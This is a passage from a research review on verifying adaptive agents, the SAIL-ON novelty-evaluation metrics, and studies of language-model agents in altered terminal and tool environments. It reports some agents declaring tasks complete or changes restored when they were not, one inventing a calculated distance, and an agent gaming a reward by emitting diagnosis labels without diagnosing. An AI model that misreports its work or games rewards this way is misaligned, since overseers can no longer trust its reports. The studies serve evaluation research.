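When a change affects the structure of its plans, the agent may have to repeat the whole check. Gordon timed such repeat checks on randomly generated plans for three agents with 45 states each, which gives 91,125 joint states. Each change allowed one more action in one state, and the properties had the form "whenever p happens, q eventually follows".

A full check took an average of 2,870 seconds (about 48 minutes) on a Sun Ultra 10 workstation. Gordon also tried a quick test that covers only the new action and the transition it joins. The action passes if it cannot be a new p and it supplies q wherever the existing actions on that transition do. This test took 0.000006 seconds. It never passes a change that breaks the property, but on plans of this size, half of its results were wrong rejections of safe changes. An agent with many possible changes to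 choose from can tolerate this because it can quickly try another.

The comparison makes the quick test look better than it is, because the full check found every violation, more than 12,000 on average, although an agent needs only one to reject a change. In other runs, where changes to plans of the same size caused no violations, building and checking the joint model took 0.77 seconds. Today's computers are much faster, but a fourth agent with 45 states would bring the number of joint states to 4.1 million.

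Stringer and colleagues note in their later paper that the model checker Agent Java PathFinder is usually very slow, and they suggest running it when the agent is idle. Cardoso and colleagues' rover could run it at night, when it has to stay still to save power, and the hospital robot could run it while charging. The agent would still need a safe way to operate until the check finished.

### Handing over to a simple controller

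Engineers can give the robot a second controller that is simple enough to verify thoroughly, and have the robot switch to it when the proof for the main one no longer applies. This design is called a Simplex architecture. The simplest fallback is to stop. In their 2020 paper, Stringer and colleagues recommend a controlled stop for systems such as drones, where learning from failure is unsafe.

The fallback's proof must not depend on the assumption that has just failed. If engineers verified an emergency stop with a braking figure of 1, the proof does not cover a robot with worn brakes. They could verify it for 0.4, the figure on a wet floor, but the robot would then have to leave a larger gap before it discovers any fault. Even on a dry floor, it would have to keep 6.25 metres from people at full speed or slow down to 0.45 metres per second. The hospital would have to accept these limits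 every day, including days when the robot never uses the fallback.

A stop also leaves the insulin undelivered, so the fallback should call a porter to collect it.

### When the repaired model is wrong too

The main objection to all these checks is that the new proof is about a repaired model, which may rest on very little data. In an example from Stringer and colleagues' later paper, a robot has tried to move from waypoint 0 to waypoint 1 five times. The first attempt succeeded, the next two took it to waypoint 3, and the last two left it where it started. Because the system gives recent failures more weight, it concludes that the action now has no effect. A model checker would then treat this conclusion as certain, even though it is based on two observations.

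Every proof is about a model, and the robot already has evidence that the old model is wrong. But engineers had time to review and test the old model, and possibly nobody has looked at the repaired one.

A more useful approach is to verify the agent for a range of models around the best estimate. If the robot measures a braking figure of 0.8, it can use the gap for 0.7, which is 3.57 metres instead of 3.125. The extra 45 centimetres allows for a measurement that is up to 0.1 too high. This works well for errors in a number but not for concepts missing from the model, since no range of braking figures accounts for doors that have begun to close by themselves.

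The robot can also treat the new proof as provisional and keep checking the proof's assumptions while it works. Fisher and colleagues mention one method for detecting violated assumptions this way, but note that its developers had tried it only on an example simpler than any real autonomous system.

Regulators face the same difficulty. According to Fisher and colleagues, certification often assumes that a system's hazards are finite, can all be identified beforehand, and will not change during its life. An agent that learns can violate all three assumptions, because both its behaviour and its surroundings may change. Fisher and colleagues suggest limiting what such an agent can learn so that it cannot violate the most important properties. For a home-assistance robot, they also want some way to assess each new behaviour against the regulations. The robot would be out of service during an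 offline assessment, while an online assessment would have to be fast.

Fisher and colleagues propose using the licensing of people as a guide to what regulators should check. Regulators test a pilot's knowledge of the rules, but they take for granted that the pilot would notice if a wing came off. For software, they would have to state such expectations explicitly and test whether it can apply its knowledge in realistic scenarios. Fisher and colleagues apply their framework to seven kinds of system, from vacuum cleaners to driverless cars, but only on paper, so there is no evidence yet of how well it would work in a real certification.

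A regulator could approve a self-repairing agent's rules for changing its model as well as the original model. The hospital robot might be allowed to lower its braking figure after a few long stops, because a figure that is too low only makes it leave larger gaps and take longer. A technician might have to inspect the brakes before the robot could raise the figure again, because setting it too high could lead to an injury.

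## Measuring how fast agents detect novelty and recover

A regulator who lets a robot change its own model will want to know how soon the robot notices that something is different and how well it works afterwards. The robot's developers are poorly suited to test this, because they have anticipated any change they invent and may have built the robot to cope with it. In its 2019 call for research proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)*, DARPA objected that researchers were testing their methods on novelties they had created themselves.

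### A firewall between developers and evaluators

The SAIL-ON programme ran from 2019 to 2023. It aimed to find principles for describing and measuring novelty, to build AI systems that act effectively when novelty occurs, and to test those systems in several domains. Holder and colleagues report that DARPA chose ten teams to build agents and six to evaluate them, with a firewall between the two groups so the agent teams did not know which novelties to expect. Each agent also had to work in several domains, so a team could not tailor it to a single game.

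In *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments*, Thai, Shen and colleagues (2023) describe a test of their Monopoly agent in which they knew nothing about the novelties and the evaluators knew nothing about the agent's design.

The evaluation teams wrote novelty generators, programs that alter a game or a stream of data. Five of the domains were interactive: Angry Birds, Minecraft, Monopoly, the pole-balancing task CartPole and the shooting game VizDoom. In others, the agent had to recognise images or activities. It could not run experiments in these domains, so it depended on feedback such as the correct labels for some of the images. By the end of the programme, each agent had to handle every type of novelty in three domains and in a separate military simulation.

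The Monopoly generator can add dice, recolour properties or stretch a tax square over five squares. Kejriwal and Thomas (2025) explain in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* how much a small change can affect the game. Boardwalk and Park Place are the only two blue properties on the US board, and a player must own both before building on either. Recolouring both lime green has no effect on play, but recolouring only Boardwalk lets its owner build there at once.

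### Eight types of novelty

DARPA included a draft list of novelty types in its call and invited corrections. The teams revised the list several times, and Holder and colleagues illustrate the final version with chess.

| Type | What changes | Example in chess |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things that do not act for themselves | The board has more columns |
| Agents | Things that do act for themselves | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
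| Actions | How other agents behave | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Fixed relationships between things | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | How behaviour affects several things at once | Capturing an opponent's piece also removes the agent's piece |
| Environment | Features that belong to no particular thing | Every three turns, all pieces move forward one square |
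| Goals | What other agents are trying to achieve | A player must capture one piece of each type to win |
| Events | Series of changes that no agent directly causes | Captured pieces return after a delay |

The list helps evaluators avoid testing only one kind of change, such as new objects, but it does not rank novelties by how much they affect an agent. A slower opponent may make no difference to a chess program, while a wider board could stop it from working.

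### One trial, scored

Pinto, Renz and colleagues describe the trial procedure in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*. An agent trains on normal instances of a task, such as games or deliveries. The trial then begins with more normal instances. The evaluators introduce a novelty at a point unknown to the agent and keep it in place until the trial ends. The agent attempts each instance once and gives the probability that a change has occurred. A probability above a threshold the agent has set counts as a report of novelty. The evaluators then reset the agent and run more trials, with the novelty starting at different points. The baseline, a good conventional agent with no means of handling novelty, attempts the same tasks.

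Suppose evaluators test the hospital robot on 140 deliveries, and the doors close by themselves from the 41st onwards. The baseline completes 80 percent of its deliveries before the change and a steady 30 percent after it. The robot reports a novelty on the 46th delivery. It completes 4 of the first 10 deliveries after the change, 7 of the last 10, and 60 of all 100.

| Metric | Definition | Result |
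|---|---|---|
| Correctly detected trials (CDT) | Share of trials in which the agent reports novelty only after it begins | This trial counts |
| Detection delay (FN-CDT) | Mean number of instances missed before detection, over correctly detected trials | 5 |
| False positives (FP) | Share of trials with at least one false alarm | This trial does not count |
| Overall novelty reaction performance (ONRP) | Agent's score after the change ÷ baseline's score before it | 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 |
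| Initial novelty reaction performance (INRP) | The same, using the agent's first 10% of instances after the change | 0.40/0.80 = 0.50 |
| Overall performance task improvement (OPTI) | Agent's score after the change ÷ sum of both scores after it | 0.60/0.90 = 0.67 |
| Initial performance task improvement (IPTI) | The same, over the first 10% of those instances | 0.40/0.70 = 0.57 |
| Asymptotic performance task improvement (APTI) | The same, over the last 10% | 0.70/1.00 = 0.70 |

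A reaction performance of 1 means the agent does as well after the change as the baseline did before it. A task improvement of 0.5 means the agent and the baseline do equally well after the change. In this trial, the robot clearly beats the baseline and improves with practice, but it still completes fewer deliveries than the baseline did when the doors stayed open.

### How the scores can mislead

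Pinto and colleagues explain why the usual classifier measures, such as accuracy, are unsuitable for novelty detection. Accuracy counts every instance separately, so it depends on how many instances come before and after the novelty appears. One Angry Birds agent never correctly detected a certain novelty in 50 trials, yet its accuracy was 0.16. Another agent correctly detected a different novelty in 54 percent of trials with no false alarms, but its accuracy was only 0.14.

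The programme's own metrics have weaknesses too. An agent can have a short average detection delay while missing most novelties, because the average leaves out the trials it missed. In *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), a set of tests built on Angry Birds, an agent called Pig Shooter, which only shoots straight at the pigs, correctly detected inverted gravity in 1 percent of trials, with a mean delay of 2.5 tasks. Datalab, an agent with six strategies, detected it in 44 percent of trials but had a longer mean delay of 4.75 tasks.

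Across all eight novelties, Pig Shooter correctly detected the change in about 15 percent of trials on average, with an average delay of 5 tasks, compared with 45 percent and 8 tasks for Datalab. Each trial had 40 tasks after the change. A fairer comparison counts every trial without a correct detection as a delay of 40 tasks, which raises the average delay to about 35 tasks for Pig Shooter and 26 for Datalab.

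Luck can raise even the share of correctly detected trials. An agent that shot at random scored about 28 percent, nearly twice as much as Pig Shooter. The random agent's results varied so much that its detector, which tracked changes in the pass rate, went off at random points, some of them after the novelty began. Evaluators should therefore compare an agent's score with what chance would produce.

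Pinto and colleagues describe CDT as independent of the number of normal instances. The formula does not include that number, but a longer normal period gives an agent more opportunities for a false alarm. If an agent has a 2 percent chance of a false alarm on each normal instance, false alarms will spoil 18 percent of trials with 10 normal instances and 33 percent of trials with 20. The false-positive metric has the same problem. It also counts a trial with one false alarm the same as a trial with twenty, and gives a perfect score to an agent that never reports anything.

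Reaction performance mixes adaptation with skill. If an agent was already better than the baseline, it may score above 1 after the change without adapting at all. Some novelties also make the task easier or harder for everyone. In one of Pinto and colleagues' harder cases, an agent's reaction performance was 0.12, although it did almost three times as well as the baseline after the change. Their paper uses an earlier formula, in which 0.5 means parity:

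agent after ÷ (baseline before + agent after)

The hospital robot would score 0.43 on this formula instead of 0.75, so reaction scores from different papers may not be comparable.

Task improvement removes the effect of an easier or harder task by comparing both agents after the change. But because it is a ratio, it doesn't show how well either agent performs. An agent that completes 2 percent of its tasks when the baseline completes 1 percent scores 0.67, the same as the hospital robot. The score also depends on the choice of baseline, since almost any agent scores well against one that has stopped working. *NovelGym* (2024), a later test environment, calls for comparisons with agents of similar ability that have no special means of handling novelty.

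None of these metrics measures harm unless the underlying task score does. A robot that completes 60 percent of its deliveries and injures nobody would get the same scores as one that completes 60 percent and knocks over a patient.

How detectors rank also depends on the threshold for raising an alarm. Researchers often rank them by average performance over all possible thresholds, but a working robot has to use one. For *NovelCraft*, Feeney, Schneider and colleagues (2022) recorded images from a Minecraft agent as it built a pogo stick, and introduced 53 kinds of novelty, such as explosives, fences and unfamiliar trees. In the test episodes with a novelty, it covered at least 1 percent of the image in only about 17 percent of images. They found that the detectors with the best averages could perform worse than simpler ones when avoiding false alarms mattered most. A hospital should therefore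 compare detectors at the false-alarm rate its staff will tolerate.

### Monopoly with altered rules

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) reports an early evaluation by an independent team. Each trial had 100 games of Monopoly against three simple opponents, and a novelty began during one of the games. The evaluators used three types of novelty, each with three levels of difficulty. Under the normal rules, the agent won 76 percent of games.

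| Type and difficulty | Novelty correctly detected | Games won after the change |
|---|---|---|
| New classes of thing, easy | 40% | 71% |
| New classes of thing, medium | 47% | 65% |
| New classes of thing, hard | 48% | 29% |
| Changed attributes, easy | 90% | 70% |
| Changed attributes, medium | 90% | 94% |
| Changed attributes, hard | 75% | 62% |
| Changed layout or grouping, easy | 52% | 75% |
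| Changed layout or grouping, medium | 32% | 78% |
| Changed layout or grouping, hard | 32% | 82% |

Detection and win rates show little connection (the correlation is about 0.17). The agent missed most of the hard layout changes but won more games than before, while it detected more of the hard new classes and won far fewer games. No rival agent detected more than 24 percent of those hard new classes, yet one won 43 percent of its games.

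Two years later, Thai and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier agent, reported much better detection. The evaluators ran at least 600 tournaments of 100 games with more than 60 novelties. The new agent raised no false alarms and detected every novelty in eight of nine groups. In the ninth it detected 80 percent, because some novelties appear only after a particular action. For example, a new rule about building on the green properties has no effect until a player owns all of them, which is expensive. The types of novelty differed from those of 2021, so comparing the two sets of results gives only a rough measure of progress.

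The reaction scores in this evaluation are much less informative. They ranged from 1.13 to 1.52 after the change, but the agent's win rate was already 1.22 to 1.50 times the baseline's before it. The agent's score rose in four groups and fell in five, so the high scores mostly reflect its existing strength as a player rather than excellent adaptation.

A better test is to run the same agent with its novelty handler switched off. The evaluators did not run this comparison, but in the team's own experiments the handler raised the win rate from 76 to 83 percent for novel actions, from 68 to 82 percent for novel relations, and from 73 to 90 percent for novel interactions. These gains are evidence that the agent adapts to novelty. However, the comparison cannot separate the benefit of detecting a change from the benefit of responding to it, because the handler does both.

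### People and agents in Angry Birds

NovPhy combines eight novelties, one of each type, with five physical tasks, such as rolling an object into a pig or dropping one on it. Gamage and colleagues designed every novel task so that the player has to deal with the novelty to succeed. They tested 11 agents and 47 people, none of whom were experienced players.

In NovPhy, people detected the novelty correctly in 96 percent of trials, with a mean delay of 1.07 tasks. The best possible score is 1, because the delay includes the task on which the player reports the novelty. Only a few of the agents had to detect novelties, and the best of these did so correctly in 45 percent of trials.

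The table compares the pass rates of people and the two agents that adapted best, DQN Adapt and Relational Adapt. Both agents use reinforcement learning with an added component for handling novelty. The pass rates cover the last two of four novel tasks for people and the last 20 of 40 for agents.

| Novelty | People | DQN Adapt | Relational Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig or block has a new colour | 95% | 79% | 80% |
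| A fan blows objects sideways | 85% | 73% | 67% |
| A rising air current gets stronger | 78% | 56% | 63% |
| Round wooden objects become magnetic | 69% | 75% | 72% |
| Slingshot moves to the other side | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Gravity is inverted | 92% | 1% | 0% |
| The air current pushes down instead of up | 78% | 45% | 54% |
| A storm follows the first shot | 76% | 21% | 20% |

The zeros come from a closed-world assumption. Both agents could learn new targets, but they calculated their shots with a ready-made trajectory planner that was built for normal conditions and that they could not change. When the slingshot was on the wrong side or gravity was upside down, they could not succeed by choosing different targets. People had no fixed planner and adjusted almost at once. With magnetic objects, the agents did better than people, but only after more practice.

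The comparison favours people in some ways. They had to say after every task whether they had noticed a novelty, so they knew to look for one. They also saw at most four normal tasks per trial, compared with up to 40 for the agents, so they had fewer chances to raise a false alarm. But the evaluators told the learning agents when the novelty had begun, which favours the agents. The agents date from 2023 or earlier, long before language models beat the human baseline on most levels of ARC-AGI-3, so these results do not show how far people are ahead of current systems.

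### Does an agent need to notice?

Holder and colleagues found that performance after a change did not depend directly on accurate detection, partly because some agents were robust. A novelty barely affected these agents because their method did not rely on whatever had changed. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues designed some of this robustness into their Monopoly agent, which values each move using quantities such as rents and looks only one move ahead. The agent can read some of these quantities directly from the current game state, so a changed rent can alter its decisions even if it never reports a novelty.

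This is a strong argument for building robust agents first. A robot that always leaves people plenty of room will cope with slightly worn brakes from the first delivery, while an agent that relies on detection works badly until it notices the change and adapts. Detection also takes time and computing power, and exploring for novelties takes time away from the task. Holder and colleagues therefore advise developers to balance robustness and detection.

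But robustness can hide a problem until it is serious. If the hospital robot's brakes keep wearing down, it will keep delivering without incident until its safety margin runs out. A robot that measures how well it stops could call a technician months earlier. Unless the robot detects the change, its engineers also won't know that a proof based on the brakes' original performance no longer applies.

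An agent that notices something wrong can also stop, even if it doesn't know how to continue. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) gives partial credit for stopping in the programme's military simulation. An agent scores 1 for destroying its target without friendly casualties, 0.5 for giving up the mission without casualties, and 0 for failing with casualties or running out of time. The paper treats a score of 1 as proof that the agent detected and characterised the novelty. That inference is unsafe because a robust agent could score 1 without noticing the novelty.

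NovPhy's data on people support both arguments. When the air current became stronger in the simplest task, people who did not notice adapted as well as those who did, because they only had to change their aim a little. In a few other combinations of novelty and task, such as a magnetic object that had to slide, people who took longer to notice tended to do worse afterwards. Noticing seems to matter more when a small correction is not enough.

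Agents in the final phase also had to characterise each novelty by describing what had changed in terms of the eight types. Holder and colleagues found that this did not significantly help them adapt, perhaps because a type is too vague to act on. An agent that knows only that "the environment" has changed does not know what to do differently. Thai and colleagues' agent can be more specific. If it pays the jail fine, normally $50, and its cash falls from $500 to $477, it concludes that the fine is now $23 and uses that figure in its plans. The programme's finding is therefore weak evidence against Mohan and colleagues' HYDRA or Loyall and colleagues' Coltrane, which characterise a change by repairing their models. A precise description can also help the people who maintain a machine, but none of the metrics measures that benefit.

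*Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* argues that machines operating in open worlds should be able to detect, characterise and adapt to unexpected changes. The programme's results suggest that adapting matters most if performance is the only concern. Detection deserves more weight than those results suggest when safety also matters, because a machine that detects a change can stop or call for help.

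### Predicting which novelties will be hard

DARPA had hoped for a theory of novelty that included measures of how difficult each kind is for AI systems. Holder and colleagues conclude that there is still no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance, partly because difficulty depends so much on the agent. In Monopoly, for example, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' agent won more often with the layout changes that the evaluators had rated "hard" than with other layout changes, and it won more games with "medium" changes to attributes than with "easy" ones.

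Some narrower predictions have worked. *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction* (2022) estimates difficulty from how a novelty changes the set of possible solutions. On average, agents that could adapt passed fewer tasks as the predicted difficulty rose. *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (2021) proposes a separate measure of how hard new objects are to detect in Angry Birds, so that evaluators do not credit an agent's skill when the novelty was easy to detect. In *Understanding and estimating domain complexity across domains* (2023), Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues distinguish a domain's own complexity from the complexity that depends on the agent.

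These methods may help evaluators build a balanced test. But a hospital could not use them to predict how its robot will cope with a change nobody has thought of, because evaluators have to describe a novelty before they can estimate its difficulty.

### Tests that reviewers cannot check

Holder and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the novelties makes it difficult for reviewers to verify results. In the 2021 Monopoly evaluation, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' agent won only 29 percent of its games with hard new classes of novelty, but the evaluators had not told them what those novelties were. So neither they nor their readers could work out why the agent lost or check whether the test was fair.

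Publishing everything would be worse, because developers could then write code for each novelty, and a high score would no longer be evidence that an agent can handle changes its developers did not foresee. The official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard excludes public games for this reason. A reasonable compromise is to publish each set of novelties after it is retired and to let an independent auditor inspect the current set in confidence.

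Even a perfect firewall hides only what the novelty is and when it begins. Pinto and colleagues assume that agents know each trial will contain exactly one change, which will last until the end. An agent can exploit this by adapting once and never checking whether the old conditions have returned. In a hospital, a robot that had learned to move slowly along the freshly mopped north corridor would keep doing so after the floor dried an hour later. SAIL-ON's scores would not reveal this fault, because conditions in its trials never return to normal.

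## Testing language-model agents whose assumptions are unwritten

An engineer can find out what the hospital robot assumes by reading its planning domain and looking for every "not" in its plans. A language-model agent has no such file, so a tester has to infer its assumptions from what it does. The agent receives an instruction in English, types commands into a terminal, reads the output and decides what to type next. If it saves its results in a folder called /workspace, it assumes that it may write there, probably because that was usually true in its training data.

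### Breaking one assumption at a time

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, describe a program called AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection) that finds such assumptions and breaks them. One of its tasks supplies a table of three software releases as a text file and asks for one configuration file per release. AGNI works in six steps:

1. The language model GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. AGNI keeps the task only if at least one attempt passes the task's tests.
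2. GPT-5.5, now acting as an analyst, reads the attempts and lists what they relied on. A script that skips only the first line of the table, for example, assumes that the column names appear nowhere else.
3. It proposes changes that would break these assumptions. They may affect what the agent can see, how it can act, what it is allowed to do or how the computer responds. Here, the column names appear again above the third release.
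4. It builds the altered environment and writes an adapted solution. The instruction and the standard of success stay the same.
5. AGNI runs both solutions. The adapted one must pass and the old one must fail. The old script now produces four files instead of three.
6. GPT-5.5 attempts the altered task eight times without being told of the change. At least one attempt must pass, every passing attempt must deal with the change, and none may cheat.

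Running the old solution filters out changes that make no difference, and running the adapted solution filters out tasks that have become impossible. Singh and colleagues selected 345 pairs of original and altered terminal tasks for testing: 140 from Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2.

Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, produced four files in two of its attempts at the altered release task. In one attempt it read the table, found the repeated line, rebuilt the files and passed every test. In the other it attributed the problem to a blank line without checking, tried to delete the wrong file and declared the task complete, although its own count still showed four files.

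In a different task, the agent must count the log lines that contain words such as "ERROR". The altered logs hold the same text in another encoding, which puts a zero byte between the letters, so an ordinary search finds nothing. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 noted that counts of zero looked suspicious, repeated the search and concluded that the words were absent. This is negation as failure, and the conclusion was wrong because the search could not have found the words. In one of its attempts, the weaker GPT-5.4-mini inspected the bytes, identified the encoding and counted correctly.

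### The adaptation gap

Singh and colleagues measure the effect of a change with two quantities:

adaptation gap = success on original tasks − success on altered tasks

recovery fraction = (success when told of the change − success on altered tasks) / adaptation gap

Suppose an agent completes 80 percent of the original tasks, 50 percent of the altered ones, and 71 percent of the altered ones when the instruction mentions the change. Its adaptation gap is 30 percentage points and its recovery fraction is 21/30, or 70 percent.

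Seven models attempted each task five times. The table gives the results for Endless Terminals. Its last column shows in how many attempts at altered tasks the model repeated an approach that had already failed, or tried a superficial variant of it.

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Share of successes lost | Attempts that repeated a failed approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 23% | 10% |
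| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 19% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 17% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 34% | 15% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 51% | 41% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 63% | 28% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 63% | 28% |
| Average | 84.1% | 53.4% | 37% | 22% |

Average success also fell on TB-Lite, from 63.6 to 37.6 percent, and on Terminal-Bench 2, from 56.2 to 39.8 percent. A model's success on the original tasks does not reliably predict how well it adapts. GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original Endless Terminals tasks, but trailed both by more than 12 points once the environment changed.

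The gap can mislead when models differ in skill, because a weak model has fewer successes to lose. On Terminal-Bench 2, the gaps for Kimi-2.6 and GPT-OSS-120B are similar, at 12.4 and 14.7 points, but Kimi-2.6 lost 17 percent of its successes while GPT-OSS-120B lost more than half.

More reasoning between commands helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini's success on altered tasks rose from 41.5 percent at low reasoning effort to 61.9 percent at high effort. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and scored about 4 percentage points lower at high effort.

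When the instruction stated what had changed, but not how to deal with it, the models recovered an average of 71.7 percent of the gap (range 59.2 to 82.1 percent). A company that upgrades its servers could therefore avoid much of the damage by telling its agents what is different, if someone knows what changed. Telling an agent about the change also gives it the diagnosis and lets it plan for the new conditions from the start, so the figure does not mean that 71.7 percent of the failures came from not noticing the change.

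### Noticing without diagnosing

Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read each attempt and mark how far the agent got. An agent recognises a change when it treats some output as unexpected. It diagnoses the change when it identifies the cause well enough to guide a response, and it revises its strategy when it gets past the obstacle with a different method.

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change about equally often, in 80.6 and 80.0 percent of attempts. GPT-5.5 diagnosed it in 78.5 percent and revised its strategy in 77.5 percent, while Grok-4.20 did so in 55.3 and 47.1 percent. Diagnosis seems to matter even when an agent revises its strategy. Grok-4.20 completed 64 percent of the tasks in which it diagnosed the change before revising its strategy, and 20 percent of those in which it revised without a diagnosis.

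In one Terminal-Bench 2 task, the agent must use the version-control program Git to recover a lost update to a biography. The altered environment makes Git reuse an earlier decision to keep the old text and mark the conflict as resolved. In two attempts, Kimi-2.6 read the file and recognised that Git had kept the old biography. It retrieved the update from the project's history in one attempt, but in the other it accepted Git's "resolved" status and reported that it had restored the changes.

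### Surprises that agents ignore

An agent has to respond to a blocked command, but it can easily ignore other surprises. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer et al., 2026) tested this by leaving complete solutions where agents would come across them. On Terminal-Bench, three models saw the solution file in 79 to 81 percent of attempts but opened or ran it in only 37 to 50 percent. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, the help text described a command that would return the full solution. GPT-OSS-120B saw this text in 97.5 percent of attempts but used the command in only 0.5 percent.

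An agent might have good reason to leave such a file alone, since it could be a trap or a way of cheating. Engländer and colleagues had a language model check the reasoning in attempts where the agent saw the solution but did not use it. It found no case of an agent rejecting the solution out of suspicion, and in most cases the reasoning never mentioned the solution. The agents solved many more tasks when the instruction itself contained the solution, so they were able to use it. Still, the test would be harder to interpret for a model trained not to exploit leaked answers.

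Giving the agents a dedicated file editor as well as the command line helped them complete more tasks but made them less likely to examine a solution they had seen. Engländer and colleagues suspect that an agent with an editor starts editing by habit instead of looking around first.

Two other studies looked for where the information gets lost. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) examines 100 cases in which an agent doing household tasks in a text simulation neglected a new observation in its reasoning. Questions asked before and after the observation showed that the model's belief stayed inconsistent with its surroundings. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models in grid worlds often represented the relevant facts more reliably than they acted on them. Better handling of observations would help with the first problem, but the second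 requires agents to make better use of what they already represent.

### Changed tools, formats and rules

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared kinds of change more systematically in a setting they call OpenAgent. Their agent answers questions about places in Beijing, using 12 tools that look up coordinates, telephone numbers, distances and ticket prices. They replaced the names and telephone numbers with invented ones so that the model could not answer from memory. They trained one copy of the model Qwen2.5-7B to imitate worked examples and another by trial and error, rewarding correct answers.

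The table shows the accuracy of both copies at the end of training. When a change affected only one tool, the figures are for the tool that returns adult ticket prices.

| Change | Trained by imitation | Trained by trial and error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 91% |
| Results arrive as a sentence instead of structured data | 82% | 90% |
| The discount rate in the tool's description changes | 69% | 92% |
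| A random code replaces the tool's name | 67% | 79% |
| The tool fails, and its error message names a replacement | 49% | 89% |
| The tool returns nothing, but a replacement exists | 46% | 50% |
| The familiar name now belongs to a tool with another purpose | 41% | 64% |
| Tools must run in the reverse order | 40% | 44% |

Both copies coped with a new format. The copy trained by trial and error also followed explicit corrections well, but it did little better than the other copy when a tool returned nothing or the order of the steps was reversed. An empty result contains no hint of what to do, so the agent has to infer that something is wrong.

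Neither copy reliably refused to answer when a tool failed and had no replacement. The copy trained by imitation refused in only 0.2 percent of such cases. In one example, it gave a distance of 10,343.2 metres as if it had calculated it. In a similar case, the other copy reported that the tool was unavailable but then assumed a distance of 10,000 metres.

These results come from one small model whose family dates from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence of how current agents behave. The pattern is less likely to be a product of the artificial tools, because Lv and colleagues found the same trends after replacing the distance tool with a real driving-distance service and retraining both copies.

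### Training on altered environments

If an agent learned its assumptions in training, different training might weaken them. Singh and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B. Each training set contained 8,000 tasks, and the test used pairs from Endless Terminals that the model had not seen.

| Training | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 80% |
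| Ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 80% |
| Ordinary tasks, plus predicting the terminal's output | 68.7% | 26.3% | 62% |
| Half ordinary tasks, half altered versions of other tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 51% |
| 4,000 tasks, each in its original and altered form | 59.8% | 29.5% | 51% |
| The same pairs, with the agent labelling each command's purpose | 64.3% | 37.9% | 41% |

Ordinary training widened the gap between success on original and altered tasks from 29 to 46 points, but only because the model solved more of the original tasks. Altering the tasks eliminated four-fifths of its successes both before and after training. Replacing half of the ordinary training tasks with altered ones more than doubled success on altered tasks and barely reduced success on the original ones. Training the model to predict the terminal's output also reduced the share of successes lost, even without any altered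 tasks in training.

In the last version, the agent had to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Singh and colleagues then tried rewarding these steps directly, with poor results. Under one reward scheme, the agent learned to produce the labels more often without getting better at diagnosis. It followed 88.2 percent of failures with a "diagnose" or "revise" label, up from 31.5 percent, but the share of its commands that failed rose from 17 to 41 percent, and its success on altered tasks fell to 25.1 percent.

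A reward can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes occurs and succeeds. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies this in text puzzles where a default tool usually works but the agent must sometimes switch to another. Across 400 training runs, it relates the outcome of training to how often the untrained model would have tried the other tool and succeeded. An agent trained only on tasks where its first strategy works has few chances to succeed by switching, which may be why training on altered tasks helps.

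Lv and colleagues applied a similar approach to imitation, altering 30 percent of the worked examples. Refusals after a fatal tool error rose from 0.2 to 99.6 percent, and the accuracy lost to misleading tool names fell from about 50 percent to 4. But each type of altered example mainly fixed its own type of failure. Examples with unexpected feedback almost eliminated the accuracy loss after tool changes, but the agent refused only 1.7 percent of impossible tasks. Examples with fatal errors mainly increased refusals and did less to reduce the accuracy loss.

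All training on altered examples calls for caution, because an agent may learn the specific things that go wrong in those examples instead of a general habit of checking. Singh and colleagues tested the model on new tasks, but AGNI produced the changes for both training and testing. On TB-Lite, a separate source of tasks, success on altered versions rose only from 2.7 to 5.0 percent. Engländer and colleagues tried three kinds of additional training to make agents use unexpected information, including examples in which files disappeared and came back, but none worked.

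### Newer models

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested some models newer than GPT-5.5, which dates from April 2026, on a different kind of task. These included GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The agent sees a series of cases, each described by several numbers, and picks one of four actions according to a hidden rule. It can try out cases of its own to learn the rule. Partway through, the rule changes without notice. One of its factors is replaced, and the effect of another is reversed.

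On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67 and GPT-6 Sol 62. Six of the eight models had learned enough for their scores to have room to fall, and those scores dropped by an average of 27 points immediately after the change. By the end they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. In 36 percent of the episodes that allowed a comparison, the agent gave the same description of the rule before and after the change.

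Making agents try more cases did not improve their score, which fell by 2 points as the average number of cases rose from 34 to 54. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents chose uninformative cases. Repeating an old test is informative because a different result is direct evidence of a change. Within most models, agents also described the change more accurately in episodes where they repeated more tests.

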